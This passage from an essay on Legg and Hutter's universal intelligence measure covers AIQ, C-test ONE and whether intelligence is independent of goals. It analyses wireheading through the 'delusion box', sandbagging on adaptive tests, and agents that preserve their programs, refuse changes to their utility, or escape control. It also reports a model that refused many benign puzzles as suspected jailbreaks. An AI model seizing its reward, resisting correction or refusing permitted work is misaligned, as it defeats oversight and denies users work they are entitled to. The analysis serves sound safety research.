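2. It picks an unused environment of about the current complexity and lets the agent play until the time is up.
3. It multiplies the complexity by 1 plus half the agent's average reward. From level 4, an average of 0.5 raises the level to 5 and an average of −0.5 lowers it to 3.
4. It increases the time allowed by half and returns to step 2.

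The score at any moment is the mean of the agent's average rewards so far. Because the level moves in proportion to the reward, an agent that fails on purpose to return to easy environments loses reward as the level drops.

The time allowance passes one second in the 36th environment, less than three seconds after the start. But it keeps growing by half, so a one-hour test ends in its 53rd environment. If a person can do nothing useful in less than a second, they earn 0 in the first 35 environments and can't score more than about 0.34 overall, however well they do in the other 18. A fast program could score close to 1. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe recognised that slow agents collect many zeros and offered a version that counts rounds instead of seconds. They recommended giving an unknown subject both versions, since a low score on the timed one and a high score on the other would point to a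 slow but intelligent agent.

One of their sample environments is a 9 × 9 grid of cells that wraps around at the edges. Two objects, called Good and Evil, move through it along repeating paths. The agent's reward rises as it gets closer to Good and further from Evil. For example, standing on Good with Evil four cells away earns 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. In a simple case, Good always moves left and Evil always moves right. An agent can wander until its reward exceeds 0.5, which happens only on Good's cell, and then keep moving left. The test would then move on to objects with longer and less obvious paths.

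Their table for a random agent, a person and a superintelligent agent gives expected results, not measured ones. They wrote that it was "still an open question" whether the test could assess a person or an ape in a practical amount of time.

### People and a Q-learning program take the same test

In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera, with Dowe, Hernández-Orallo and others, gave an interactive test of this kind to people and to a Q-learning program. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In its simplest form, it keeps a table estimating the future reward for each action in each situation, and corrects the estimates as rewards come in.

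*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes a test that compared people with a Q-learning program. Each environment had 3, 6 or 9 states with random connections between them, and the states that brought reward or punishment changed along a fixed random path. The experimenters measured each environment's complexity by compressing a description of it with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. The people did no better than the Q-learning program.

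Legg and Hutter had wondered in 2007 whether people might score no better than some machine learning algorithms, and in this test they scored no better. But a person can learn to drive, cook and speak a language, and a table with a few dozen entries can't, so a test that scores the two equally is missing most of what people call intelligence. Legg and Veness suspected that the cause was the environments, whose simple, random structure suits an algorithm better than a human. They also pointed out that the environments did not come from a universal machine, so in their view the test departed significantly from Υ.

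The result therefore counts against this set of environments more than against the definition. But Υ's environments are just as abstract, so the result is also a reason to doubt that Υ would rank people and machines in the expected order.

### Random programs as environments

Legg and Veness stayed closer to the formula. Their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient or AIQ, rests on the fact behind Solomonoff's prior, that coin tosses produce a program of length ℓ with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Random programs therefore already turn up in proportion to their weights. The tester can draw *N* programs, run the agent once in each and take the plain average:

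$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat V^{\pi}_{p_i}$$

Here $\hat V^{\pi}_{p_i}$ is the reward the agent actually earned with program $p_i$. In the earlier example with environments A, B and C, 32 draws would on average produce A eight times, B four times, C once, and none of them in the other 19 draws. The generalist would collect 8 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.1 = 8.9. Dividing by 32 gives 0.278, the same as the weighted sum.

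This saves a lot of computation because the test doesn't require finding the shortest program for each environment. Legg and Veness noted that establishing the complexity of one 15-symbol program for the C-test required running over two trillion programs. However, AIQ gives only the length of one program that produces an environment, not the environment's complexity. An environment's weight is also the combined weight of all the programs that produce it, though the shortest one contributes the most.

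The programs are written in BF, a tiny language by Urban Müller with eight symbols. The symbols move a pointer left or right along a tape of numbers, raise or lower the number under the pointer, read an input, write an output, and open or close a loop. Nearly any string of symbols is a valid program, which makes random programs easy to generate. Legg and Veness added a ninth instruction that writes a random number, so that environments can involve chance.

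In each round, the test places the agent's recent actions on the input tape and runs the program. The first number the program writes is the reward, rescaled to lie between −100 and 100, and the next is the observation. If the latest action comes first on the tape, the program "read, write, write" rewards the agent according to the action it has just chosen, so the agent gets the most reward by always choosing the highest number. Longer programs can make the reward depend on earlier actions or on a number the program has stored.

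Some programs never stop, so the test discards any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a round. Legg and Veness also ended the round as soon as a program tried to write more than it needed to, and with this rule about 90% of programs finished in time. They dropped programs that never read an input or never wrote an output, and deleted pointless code such as a "raise" followed directly by a "lower".

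An extra bit at the start of each program determines whether its rewards are negated, and the test runs every program both ways. Any agent that ignores rewards, such as one that acts at random, therefore scores 0, because its gains in one version cancel its losses in the other. Legg and Veness took the zero baseline from Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, who had obtained it by restricting the environments.

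AIQ does not use Υ's cap on total reward because there is no way to tell whether a random program will respect it. Legg and Veness considered discounting, but it would give the least weight to the late rounds, when the agent has learned the most. They chose a fixed number of rounds that all count equally.

A plain random sample wastes effort on programs that hardly distinguish agents, so Legg and Veness sorted the programs into groups by length and by the patterns of symbols in them. The test samples more often from groups in which scores vary widely, then corrects for this in the average. This cut the work to about a quarter. For one of the learning agents, the share of sampled programs with ten symbols or fewer fell from almost 40% to 20%. When they looked at some of the programs, they found those with fewer than five symbols uninteresting, while many with 30 seemed incomprehensible.

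### What AIQ found

Legg and Veness tested six agents, which differ in how much of the past they take into account:

| Agent | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Random | picks any action with equal probability |
| Freq | usually takes the action with the best average reward so far, and ignores observations |
| Q(0) | Q-learning in its basic form |
| Q(λ) | Q-learning that also credits actions further back for a reward |
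| HLQ(λ) | as Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | the Monte Carlo approximation of AIXI |

With a five-symbol tape and 100,000 rounds per program, the scores rose in the order of the table. Each agent except MC-AIXI played 10,000 sampled programs. Legg and Veness tried many settings for the agents and reported the best results, so the ranking compares the algorithms at the best settings they found for this test.

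All the agents scored lower when they had fewer rounds to learn, and MC-AIXI lost its place at the top, while the other agents kept their order. MC-AIXI's model of the world is richer and takes longer to learn. Legg and Veness tried and failed to adjust it to do well in short runs. Which agent is more intelligent therefore depends on how long the test lasts, which under Υ is determined by the environments.

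They also varied MC-AIXI's search effort and memory length. More search per move consistently raised its score. A longer memory helped only up to a context of about eight, though the error margins were too wide to be sure, and the runs of 50,000 rounds may have been too short to show the benefit of a longer memory.

Legg and Veness tested, among other things, whether the choice of reference machine would spoil the measure. They tried tapes with 2, 10 and 20 symbols, larger observations, a higher limit on computing time, and programs that write the observation before the reward. The results stayed qualitatively the same, but these are all small variations on BF, and they tried no other language. They called the dependence on the machine perhaps the "most worrying potential problem" of the measure. They described their result as a single data point, but took some hope from it because BF was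 the first machine they had tried.

The result supports Legg and Hutter's guess that a natural machine puts simple agents in a sensible order, but "sensible" here means the order that experts already expected. All six algorithms are also reinforcement learners, made to do exactly what the test measures. Legg and Veness accepted that experiments can't confirm that a test of intelligence is correct, only that the theory behaves as expected when approximated.

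The infinite number of environments is only a small obstacle to estimating Υ with AIQ. If a program's score is the average reward per round, between −100 and 100, the average over a plain random sample of 10,000 programs is usually within two points of the true average. The sample doesn't measure particular skills, however. A given 30-bit program has a chance of about one in 100,000 of appearing in 10,000 draws, so the sample almost certainly won't include chess. This is consistent with Υ, which also gives chess a tiny weight.

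The estimate holds only for BF, for a fixed number of rounds and for programs that answer quickly. It can't show what would happen on another universal machine. It also can't place people on the scale, since a person making one move a second would need almost 28 hours to play 100,000 rounds with a single program.

### Language models as the reference machine

Hernández-Orallo returned to the C-test in 2026 with C-test ONE, a new version for language models. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve, and people find it hard to write questions that they can't answer themselves. A series puzzle is easier to make than to solve, because its author starts from the rule. If a formula also gives the puzzle's difficulty, an examiner can know how hard it is before anyone has solved it.

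The reference machine in C-test ONE is itself a language model. A program is a phrase in ordinary English, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", and running it means giving it to the model as a prompt. The length of a program in bits depends on how probable the model finds it: a word with a probability of one half costs one bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 costs ten. The difficulty of a puzzle is then

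$$Kt(s\mid t)=\min_{p}\left\{c(p\mid t)+\log_2\tau(p\mid t)\right\}$$

where *t* is the part of the series that the subject sees and *s* is the continuation. The minimum runs over all hints *p* that lead the model to the right continuation, *c* is the cost of the hint for a model that has already seen *t*, and τ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes on the way. Raising 2 to the power of this total gives roughly the number of steps that a systematic search for the answer would take. If the model needs no hint, only the second term is left, so a puzzle it can continue in 256 tokens has a difficulty of 8 bits.

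Hernández-Orallo deliberately gave up neutrality. Legg and Hutter wanted weights that didn't depend on any culture, but he wanted a machine on which a short program could list the kings and queens of England, because that list is simple for people. He says that SuperARC, a rival test from the same year, uses mostly binary sequences to keep such knowledge out, and that the models tested on it mostly respond with the equivalent of "print the sequence".

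Gemini 3.6 Flash, an inexpensive Google model, made up 151 puzzles from themes such as chess openings and the Beaufort scale. For 107 of them, the rule produced the same series each time the model ran it. Seventy-one of these had a single defensible continuation with Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba, as the reference machine. Given a suitable hint, Qwen3-14B produced the right continuation for 51 of the 71, which proves that a short enough description exists for each of those 51. Twelve language models then had to give the next five terms of each series three times without hints, and an attempt counted only if all five were right.

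The harder a puzzle was by the formula, the less often the models solved it. The rank correlation over the 51 puzzles was −0.79, where −1 would be a perfect inverse order. A model's ability was defined as the difficulty at which it solves half the puzzles. Ability had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and includes ten of the twelve models.

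Much simpler measures of difficulty did nearly as well. The character count of the best full description of the rule had a correlation of −0.70. The formula's advantage was larger among the harder half of the puzzles, where its correlation with the six strongest models' success was −0.48, compared with −0.31 for the length of the original rule.

The hardest puzzle was 380 bits. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had less than a one-in-three chance of success beyond about 190 bits, so a small model can certify puzzles that a much stronger one usually fails. However, only ten of the 51 puzzles are above 190 bits, too few for precise measurement in that range.

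Some of the failures were refusals to answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused in 100 of 213 attempts, perhaps because the puzzles looked like attempts to get around its safety rules. On the rest it scored 86%, with partial credit for the terms it got right before its first mistake. Hernández-Orallo used a setting that passes refused questions to another model, which seems to have written about two fifths of the answers under Fable's name. Refusals were also more common on hard puzzles, so neither the 86% nor the 52% in the table below, which gives no partial credit, is a reliable measure of Fable's ability. Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of the twelve subjects, had also written the puzzles and marked the answers.

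Unlike Legg and Veness, Hernández-Orallo replaced the reference machine. He repeated the analysis with the smaller Qwen3-8B and with Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. The table gives results for six of the models. The last two columns show the difficulty, in bits, at which a model's fitted chance of success drops below one third, as measured with two of the reference machines.

| Model | Puzzles solved (of 71) | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4-reasoning |
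|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 190 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57% | 182 | 177 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57% | 171 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52% | 165 | 174 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 105 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31% | 94 | 125 |

The twelve models rank in nearly the same order on all three machines, with rank correlations of 0.92 or higher between their abilities. But some models close in rank swap places. Haiku is ahead of Flash-Lite on one machine and well behind it on another, and the same is true of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Fable. These two machines had 51 and 38 puzzles, so chance could account for some of the swaps.

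The difficulty of single puzzles changes far more between models. Phi-4-reasoning continued a series about the pay grades of American officers without a hint, which makes it an 8-bit puzzle, while Qwen3-14B needed a hint, and for that model the puzzle has 66 bits. Another puzzle has 12 bits on Qwen3-14B and 103 on Phi-4-reasoning. A gap of 91 bits would change a weight of $2^{-K}$ by a factor of more than $10^{27}$. C-test ONE uses the bits only as a scale of difficulty and fits a curve through all the puzzles, so errors in both directions tend to cancel out. In Υ they wouldn't, because a single environment whose K was 91 bits too low could dominate the sum.

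On 28 puzzles that both reference machines (14-billion-parameter models) had certified, each machine's successes also followed its own difficulty ratings more closely than the other's, though the difference was small for Phi-4-reasoning. The choice of ratings made almost no difference for the other twelve models. Hernández-Orallo therefore left the reference machines out of the ranking.

C-test ONE has no actions or rewards, so its scores aren't estimates of Υ. It is relevant to the definition mainly because of how it measures complexity. Υ weights an environment by the length of the shortest program that produces it, while Hernández-Orallo argues for using the shortest description of an acceptable way of behaving in it, an idea that Legg had granted might have merit. The two measures agree for a letter series, because the rule that generates the series also solves it. They differ for Go.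 The rules are short, and so is a program that plays perfectly by searching every possible game, but that program would take far too long to choose a move. On this view, Go is hard because Kt counts running time. Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as the next step, with difficulty based on the solution rather than the rules.

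## 2011–2025: How far the measure is independent of an agent's goals

Every test built from the definition assumes that the subject wants to score well. The letter puzzles only work on someone who tries to continue the series, and AIQ only works on an agent that prefers high rewards to low ones. Legg and Hutter knew of this problem from animal research, where testers risk building their own motivations into the test. For example, a rat that isn't hungry does badly in a maze with cheese at the end, however well it knows the maze.

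Calling Υ "goal-independent" could therefore mean any of these things:

- The formula names no goal.
- The score averages over many goals.
- An agent's own final goal makes no difference to its score.

The formula doesn't specify a goal. The score averages over many goals, but it gives some a million times more weight than others. An agent's own final goal can also move its score from near the top of the scale to near the bottom.

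### A formula that names no goal

A measure based on a specific goal can produce strange rankings. Legg and Hutter remarked that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. They wanted a concept that was not limited to any particular set of senses, environments or goals, and the definition of Υ does not refer to offspring or any other goal.

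But this kind of independence is easy to get. If the set *E* included only chess and its variants, the formula would look the same and still name no goal, but it would measure skill at chess. What the formula measures depends on which goals the environments contain and how much each one counts.

### How much each goal counts

Suppose an agent can switch 20 lamps on and off. In each round, its reward is proportional to the number of lamps that match a target pattern. The agent can find any target by switching one lamp at a time and watching whether the reward rises or falls.

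A short program can specify the target "all lamps on". The 20 lamps have 1,048,576 possible patterns, and a typical one takes about 20 more bits to specify because it has no description much shorter than a list of each lamp's state. Under weights of $2^{-K(\mu)}$, a reward rule that is 20 bits longer gets about a millionth of the weight. An agent that performs perfectly for one arbitrary pattern and earns nothing for the others therefore gains about as much as an agent that improves its value for "all lamps on" by a millionth.

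Together, though, the million arbitrary patterns have about the same weight as "all lamps on". An agent that can learn any pattern benefits from all of them, so flexibility about goals does raise Υ. But being good at one particular complicated goal adds almost nothing to Υ, and most things people care about, such as bringing up a child well, would take a very long program to specify.

Hibbard proved that a measure that weights all goals equally can give every agent the same score. Some goals therefore have to count more than others, and Legg and Hutter gave more weight to those with short descriptions.

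The agent also has to discover the goals in Υ. If the board gives a reward only for an exact match, finding the pattern is like guessing Hutter's 20-bit password, while an agent that already had the pattern as its own goal would set the lamps correctly in the first round. Υ averages over goals set by someone else, and an agent that has to guess its goal may do badly for reasons that have little to do with how well it would pursue a goal of its own.

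### The agent that only wants to press left

In a simple example, two environments have equal weight and each lasts 100 rounds. In one, pressing the left button gives a reward of 0.01 and pressing the right button gives nothing. In the other, the rewards are swapped. A learner tries left first, stays with it if it gives a reward and otherwise switches. It gets a total reward of 1 in the first environment and 0.99 in the second, an average of 0.995. No agent can get a higher average without knowing in advance which environment it is in.

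A second agent's final goal is to press left, and it doesn't care about reward. It presses left all 200 times, so it achieves its goal perfectly but earns 1 and 0, an average of 0.5. A third agent wants as little reward as possible. It also tries left first but switches if left pays, so it earns 0.01 and 0, an average of 0.005. The third agent learns exactly as well as the first, from the same evidence and at the same speed, but gets nearly the lowest possible score.

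So Υ measures how well an agent pursues reward, and the score of an agent with a different goal depends on how often pursuing that goal happens to earn reward. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the goal is fixed in this sense. AIQ would give the left-presser a score of 0 because it also runs every program with the rewards negated. A later theorem extends this result to some versions of Υ, under which agents that ignore reward score 0.

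An agent with another goal may still collect reward as a means to that goal. Suppose an agent wants to press left as often as possible, and faces two 100-round environments, one that rewards pressing left and one that rewards pressing right. If it always presses left, it averages 0.5. Now suppose both environments tell the agent at the start which button is rewarded, and give any agent that collects reward in at least 90 rounds another 1,000 rounds without reward. Where right is rewarded, the agent does best to press right 90 times and then left for the remaining 1,010 rounds, since always pressing left would give it only 100 left presses. It scores 0.9 there and 1 in the other environment, so its average rises to 0.95.

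This works for many goals. People with very different aims in life all try hard in an exam if a job depends on it. If reward resembles money, a capable agent will usually want some, and its score will depend more on its abilities than on its goal. But the rule that makes reward useful takes extra bits to describe, so environments with such a rule weigh less than the same environments without it. In the simplest environments, reward is a number with no use. A rule can also discourage high scores. If an examiner took the buttons away from high scorers, the left-presser would score low on purpose.

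### Scoring agents by a chosen utility function

One repair is to score every agent by a chosen utility function and accept that intelligence is then relative to a goal. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau replaced the reward in AIXI's formula with an arbitrary utility function. Their general agent has beliefs about its environment, a utility function that scores every history between 0 and 1, and a horizon function that weights each future round. Using the reward as the utility gives the usual reinforcement learner, and other utility functions give agents with other goals.

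Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, made the same change to the measure. Without the parts of their definition that deal with limited resources and with agents that rewrite themselves, it amounts to

$$\Upsilon_u(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}w_\mu\,\mathbf{E}^\pi_\mu\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma_t\,u(h_t)\right],$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to round *t*, *u* is the utility function, and the discounts $\gamma_t$ add up to 1. The weights $w_\mu$ can be Legg and Hutter's, but Orseau and Ring preferred to adjust them using everything we know about the real world.

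The three button-pressers show how much the choice of *u* matters. The table gives each agent's average over the two original environments, with all 100 rounds counting equally.

| Agent | Utility: reward earned | Utility: share of left presses | Utility: reward missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 0.995 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Left-presser | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reward-avoider | 0.005 | 0.505 | 0.995 |

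Each agent ranks first when scored by its own goal. This removes the unfairness to the left-presser, but it also removes much of what made Υ a measure of general ability. For example, a brick resting on the left button scores 1 in the middle column. A high score indicates general ability only if the chosen goal is hard to achieve in many environments, and whoever chooses *u* has to judge whether it is.

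Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't score each agent by its own utility function. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* explains that doing so would favour agents whose functions simply assign high values. An agent whose utility function assigns 0.99 to every history would score 0.99 without doing anything. One could rescale each function so that the worst achievable result counts as 0 and the best as 1, but then all three button-pressers would score 1, and so would the brick if we say that its goal is to press left.

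Any behaviour, even a brick's, maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to the histories in which the agent behaves that way and 0 to all others. A reader's comment under the essay *Measuring intelligence and reverse-engineering goals* makes the same point and concludes that maximising a utility function is the wrong way to think about agents. The comment proposes that an intelligent agent creates its own representations of possible goals and steers towards them, and that it is more intelligent the more varied the goals it can reach. Another remedy is to credit an agent with a goal only if any equally successful agent would need a long program. A brick that always presses left would fail this test, because a program that does the same is very short.

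Measuring the variety of goals that an agent can reach means averaging over goals again. An examiner could describe many utility functions to the agent and let it act on each one, but would have to decide how to weight them. The agent would also have to understand the descriptions, and Legg and Hutter used rewards because dogs and simple programs can't do that.

### Agents that take control of their own reward

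Υ also depends on an assumption about where rewards come from. Ring and Orseau let their agents use a "delusion box", a device that changes observations and rewards from the rest of the environment before the agent receives them. The agent decides how the box changes them. They argued that a reward-maximising agent would set the box to show a reward of 1 in every round.

Suppose the agent believes with probability *P* that the box exists, and expects an average reward of 0.8 from its intended task if it does. Trying to use the box gives an expected reward of at least *P*. Doing the intended task instead gives at most 0.8*P* + (1 − *P*), assuming the maximum reward of 1 if there is no box. Trying to use the box is therefore better once *P* exceeds 1/1.2, or about 83%. The agent can become this confident by exploring. In general, the threshold is 1/(2 − *r*), where *r* is the average reward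 the agent expects from its intended task if the box exists.

They then applied the argument to agents with other utility functions:

- An agent that wants to reach a goal, and recognises success by its observations, sets the box to show the observations that mean success.
- An agent that wants to predict its next observation sets the box to show something predictable.
- An agent that wants knowledge, and so prefers observations that rule out as many environments as possible, won't keep using the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has chosen itself.

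Ring and Orseau called these results "statements" with "arguments", not theorems with proofs. The conclusion about reward is still hard to avoid, because it follows directly from what the agent maximises. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) compared the delusion box with a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which a rat pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of its own brain. Hibbard considered the analogy exact for agents that maximise reward, but pointed out that other agents have no reward signal to increase.

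An environment with a delusion box can be computable, so Υ can include it in its sum if its total reward stays within the limit. An agent that takes control of its reward there gets the full score, and one that keeps working at the task its designers intended gets less. This is consistent, because reward is the only goal in Υ. It is a problem only for people who want to use reward to give an agent some other goal. Legg and Hutter's comparison with a dog that learns many tricks for treats works as long as the dog can't get the treats without doing the tricks. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* concludes that AIXI "cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks" because it would eventually take control of its own reward.

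Ring and Orseau added that the one remaining threat to such an agent is that someone might change its program. In a simplified case, they argued, the ideal reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its program intact. An observer therefore could not tell from an agent's behaviour which of these two utility functions it has.

### Goals about the world

To address the delusion box, Hibbard made utility depend on the state of the world instead of on what the agent sees. He gave his own dogs as an example. He could not see them, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged their happiness by his mental model of the kitchen.

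In *Model-based Utility Functions* the agent works in two steps. It uses its history of actions and observations to find the most probable model of its environment, and then it calculates utility from the states of that model:

$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

Here *q* is the learned model, *z* is a possible sequence of its hidden states, and $u_q$ scores the history and hidden states together. Utility is thus the average score over all the hidden-state sequences that might have occurred, given what the agent has done and seen.

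For example, suppose an agent wants a lamp to be on. The lamp is on with probability 0.5 if nobody touches it, and the agent has a switch that turns it on with probability 0.9. The agent can also set a delusion box to show it a lit lamp. If utility depends on what the agent sees, the box has an expected utility of 1 and the switch 0.9, so the agent uses the box. If utility depends on the agent's model of the world, the agent knows that it set the box itself, so the picture is no evidence about the lamp. The box then has an expected utility of 0.5, and the agent uses the switch.

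Hibbard demonstrated this with two examples and said he had no proof for a broad class of agents. A later paper, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), shows that basing utility on states isn't enough on its own. A state can include the condition of the agent's own sensors, so a utility function that scores each state by the reward those sensors would report gives the highest score to states in which the agent has tampered with them.

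Model-based utility also needs prior knowledge of the environment. Hibbard distinguished environments that a designer knows completely, such as chess, from those known partly, such as the physical world, and those about which nobody knows anything. He considered a model-based utility function impossible to define in the last case. "The lamp is on" has no meaning in an environment without lamps, and many environments in Υ contain nothing we would recognise. A utility function over histories applies in all of them, but the agent may be able to satisfy it by deceiving itself. A utility function over states of the world avoids this problem, but it applies only in environments that contain the things it refers to. Hibbard's repair is therefore useful for building agents, but it can't replace reward in a measure that covers every computable environment.

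### Which goals have an ideal agent

In 2025, Wyeth and Hutter returned to utility functions over histories and asked which of them an AIXI-like agent can maximise. Like AIXI, their agent uses the universal mixture ξ as its beliefs, but it chooses the policy with the highest expected utility instead of the highest expected reward.

For some goals, no best policy exists. In one example, an agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/*t*, where *t* is the round in which it first takes a certain action. Acting in round 10 gives 0.9 and acting in round 100 gives 0.99. Waiting one more round before acting is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

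They ruled out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means that a long enough early part of a history settles its utility almost completely. A sum of rewards between 0 and 1 in which round *t* counts $2^{-t}$ is continuous, because after 20 rounds, later rounds can change the total by less than one millionth. The payment of 1 − 1/*t* isn't, because even after a million rounds of waiting the utility may turn out to be nearly 1 or exactly 0.

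Every continuous utility function has an optimal policy. Wyeth and Hutter derived this from general theorems. The idea is to take a sequence of policies whose expected utilities approach the least upper bound over all policies. There are finitely many actions, so infinitely many of these policies agree on what to do in the first round. Infinitely many of those also agree on what to do in the second round after each possible response, and so on. These shared choices form a single policy. By continuity, its expected utility equals the least upper bound, so it is optimal.

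Their version also makes explicit an assumption about what happens when a history ends. Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing output, and one interpretation is that the agent might die. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 2 but ends the interaction half the time, before the reward. Rewards in round *t* are weighted by $2^{-t}$. If rounds after the end have no value, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth only 2/3. If the utility function instead valued every round after the end at 2, always choosing the risky action would be worth 2.

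In AIXI's usual form, rewards are never negative, so dying is never better than continuing. Wyeth and Hutter mention earlier work showing that agents with negative rewards can become suicidal. They also propose interpreting the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, rather than as death, and assuming the worst about it. When rewards are non-negative and include 0, this gives the same values as before, since the worst that can follow is no more reward.

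### From AIXI to the orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end. The thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs alone don't motivate anyone, but Bostrom argued that it doesn't depend on Hume being right, because an agent's basic desires might outweigh any motivation its beliefs gave it.

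Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended a version limited to goals that aren't too complicated for the agent and that don't refer to its own intelligence. He considered ideal agents separately from ones that someone could build. AIXI is the natural example of an ideal agent, and the argument from it goes like this:

1. AIXI's beliefs come from the universal mixture, and its choices come from a search through possible futures.
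2. Neither of these depends on the reward. Replacing the reward with another suitable utility function changes which futures the search prefers, but not the beliefs or the search.
3. An optimal policy exists for each such function.
4. So for every suitable goal there is an ideal agent that predicts and plans as well as AIXI does.

Wyeth and Hutter's theorem now supplies the third step for all continuous utility functions. They didn't draw the conclusion about orthogonality themselves.

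The argument is sound if intelligence means predicting and planning well, as Bostrom meant, but not if it means Υ. An AIXI-like agent that wants only to press left may consider every computable environment and trillions of futures, but it always presses left. It behaves exactly like the brick, so it gets the same Υ. Legg and Hutter said that they didn't care how an agent works inside as long as it performs well. By that standard, changing AIXI's goal can reduce its intelligence from the maximum to almost nothing, so intelligence and final goals are not independent.

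Describing the left-pressing agent as highly intelligent requires considering how it makes its choices, or what it would do if pressing left were difficult. If someone blocked the left button, this agent would find a way to unblock it and the brick would not. A goal-relative measure like Orseau and Ring's can capture this difference if it includes such environments. The orthogonality thesis therefore fits with measures that use a fixed utility function, or with Bostrom's description of intelligence as a skill, but Υ in its original form doesn't support it.

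### Limited and trained agents

It is also easy to prove that a best agent exists among limited agents, but this shows less. There are finitely many programs of up to 1,000 bits, so for any utility function, one of them has the highest expected utility. That program may still be a poor agent. If describing the goal takes 900 bits, the remaining 100 may be too few for any program to pursue it competently. Armstrong's condition that goals must not be too complicated deals with this case.

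Orseau and Ring noted that the best agent may have no representation of its goal, because the utility function is part of the definition of the best agent but need not appear anywhere inside it. They described an agent as a pattern of cells in a simulated world like John Conway's *Game of Life*, with a utility of 1 for as long as one part of the pattern, its "heart", stays intact. The best pattern might have to detect and avoid dangers, but if the dangers are simple, a thick wall might be enough. A comment under *Save the Princess*, an essay on AIXI and utility, similarly describes an agent as the starting state of a machine and defines its intelligence as its expected utility. On such definitions, an agent can be the best for a goal without wanting anything.

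The argument from AIXI holds up better for real programs that plan. MC-AIXI-CTW samples possible futures from its model and adds up the rewards in each. A programmer could replace the sum with any other quantity that is quick to calculate from the history, and the model and the search would work as before. But the program wouldn't be equally good at every goal. If only one future in a trillion achieved a goal, and the rest gave no hint of how to get there, the search would almost certainly miss it. At best, then, the same skill can be applied to many goals, with varying success.

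Other programs don't separate skill from goals so neatly. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes a program, published by DeepMind in 2013, that learned seven Atari video games from the picture on the screen and the score, and surpassed the best human players on three of them. It had no model of how the games work, and instead learned how valuable each action was for the score. Someone who wanted it to finish a game in a particular position, whatever the score, would therefore have to train it again. With such a program, one can't simply change the goal and keep the skill, as the argument from AIXI suggests one can. This doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, because training a second program for the new goal may be just as feasible.

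We can also infer little about what training will produce from the fact that an agent exists. Suppose training takes place only in the environment that rewards left. The learner and the left-presser behave identically there and earn the same reward, so no amount of reward data can distinguish them. If the test environment rewards right, the learner earns 0.99 and the left-presser earns 0. Which of these agents a training method tends to produce depends on the method, and the theorems about ideal agents don't cover this.

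Armstrong had a separate argument about agents that someone could build. If the thesis were false for some goal, nobody could ever design an efficient agent with that goal, however much time, knowledge and computing power they had. Even a human society strongly motivated to pursue the goal would have to fail at it. These consequences are implausible for most goals that are easy to state. The argument is probably better evidence about real agents than anything derived from AIXI, but it only concerns what is possible, so capable agents could still have a strong tendency to end up with similar goals.

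### Whether intelligence includes judging goals

In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that "intelligence" has two meanings in this debate. Instrumental intelligence is the ability to find good means to given ends. General intelligence, the kind people have, includes thinking about the ends themselves and whether they are worth pursuing. Müller and Cannon accepted that instrumental intelligence can go with any goal but denied this for general intelligence.

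Müller and Cannon criticized an argument that superintelligent machines would endanger humanity. One premise is that machines will become more intelligent than people and escape human control, which Müller and Cannon think requires general intelligence. The other is the orthogonality thesis, which requires instrumental intelligence. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

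A defender of the thesis can reply that a machine doesn't need to judge its ends well to escape control. It needs to predict and plan well in many areas, which is still instrumental intelligence. The objection is stronger against the assumption that an agent with broad human-like abilities would never question its goals. People do give up ambitions they once held for their own sake, and it isn't obvious that they do so only to serve a deeper, unchanging goal.

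The defender can also ask by what standard the agent would judge its goals. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proved that, under some common assumptions, agents that can change their own utility functions will choose not to, because they evaluate the change by their current function. The left-presser would refuse a pill that made it love pressing right, because it now places no value on a future full of right presses. But the proof assumes an agent that maximises a utility function, and Müller and Cannon dispute, among other things, whether every highly intelligent agent must do so.

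Some philosophers believe that there are facts about which ends are worth pursuing, and that anyone who fully understood them would be motivated to pursue those ends. If so, a sufficiently intelligent agent could not have just any goal. But knowing moral facts doesn't always motivate people. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of people with antisocial personality disorder, who often know the social norms but use them to predict and manipulate others. Hibbard expected that what a machine learned about law and morality would likewise become part of its model of the world without automatically changing its utility function. If human approval had a high utility, though, the machine would have a reason to behave well.

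No result about Υ can settle this dispute, because an agent does not score higher on Υ for judging its goals well. Each environment in the sum has its own reward rule, and an agent that judged the rule foolish and acted on that judgment would lose reward.

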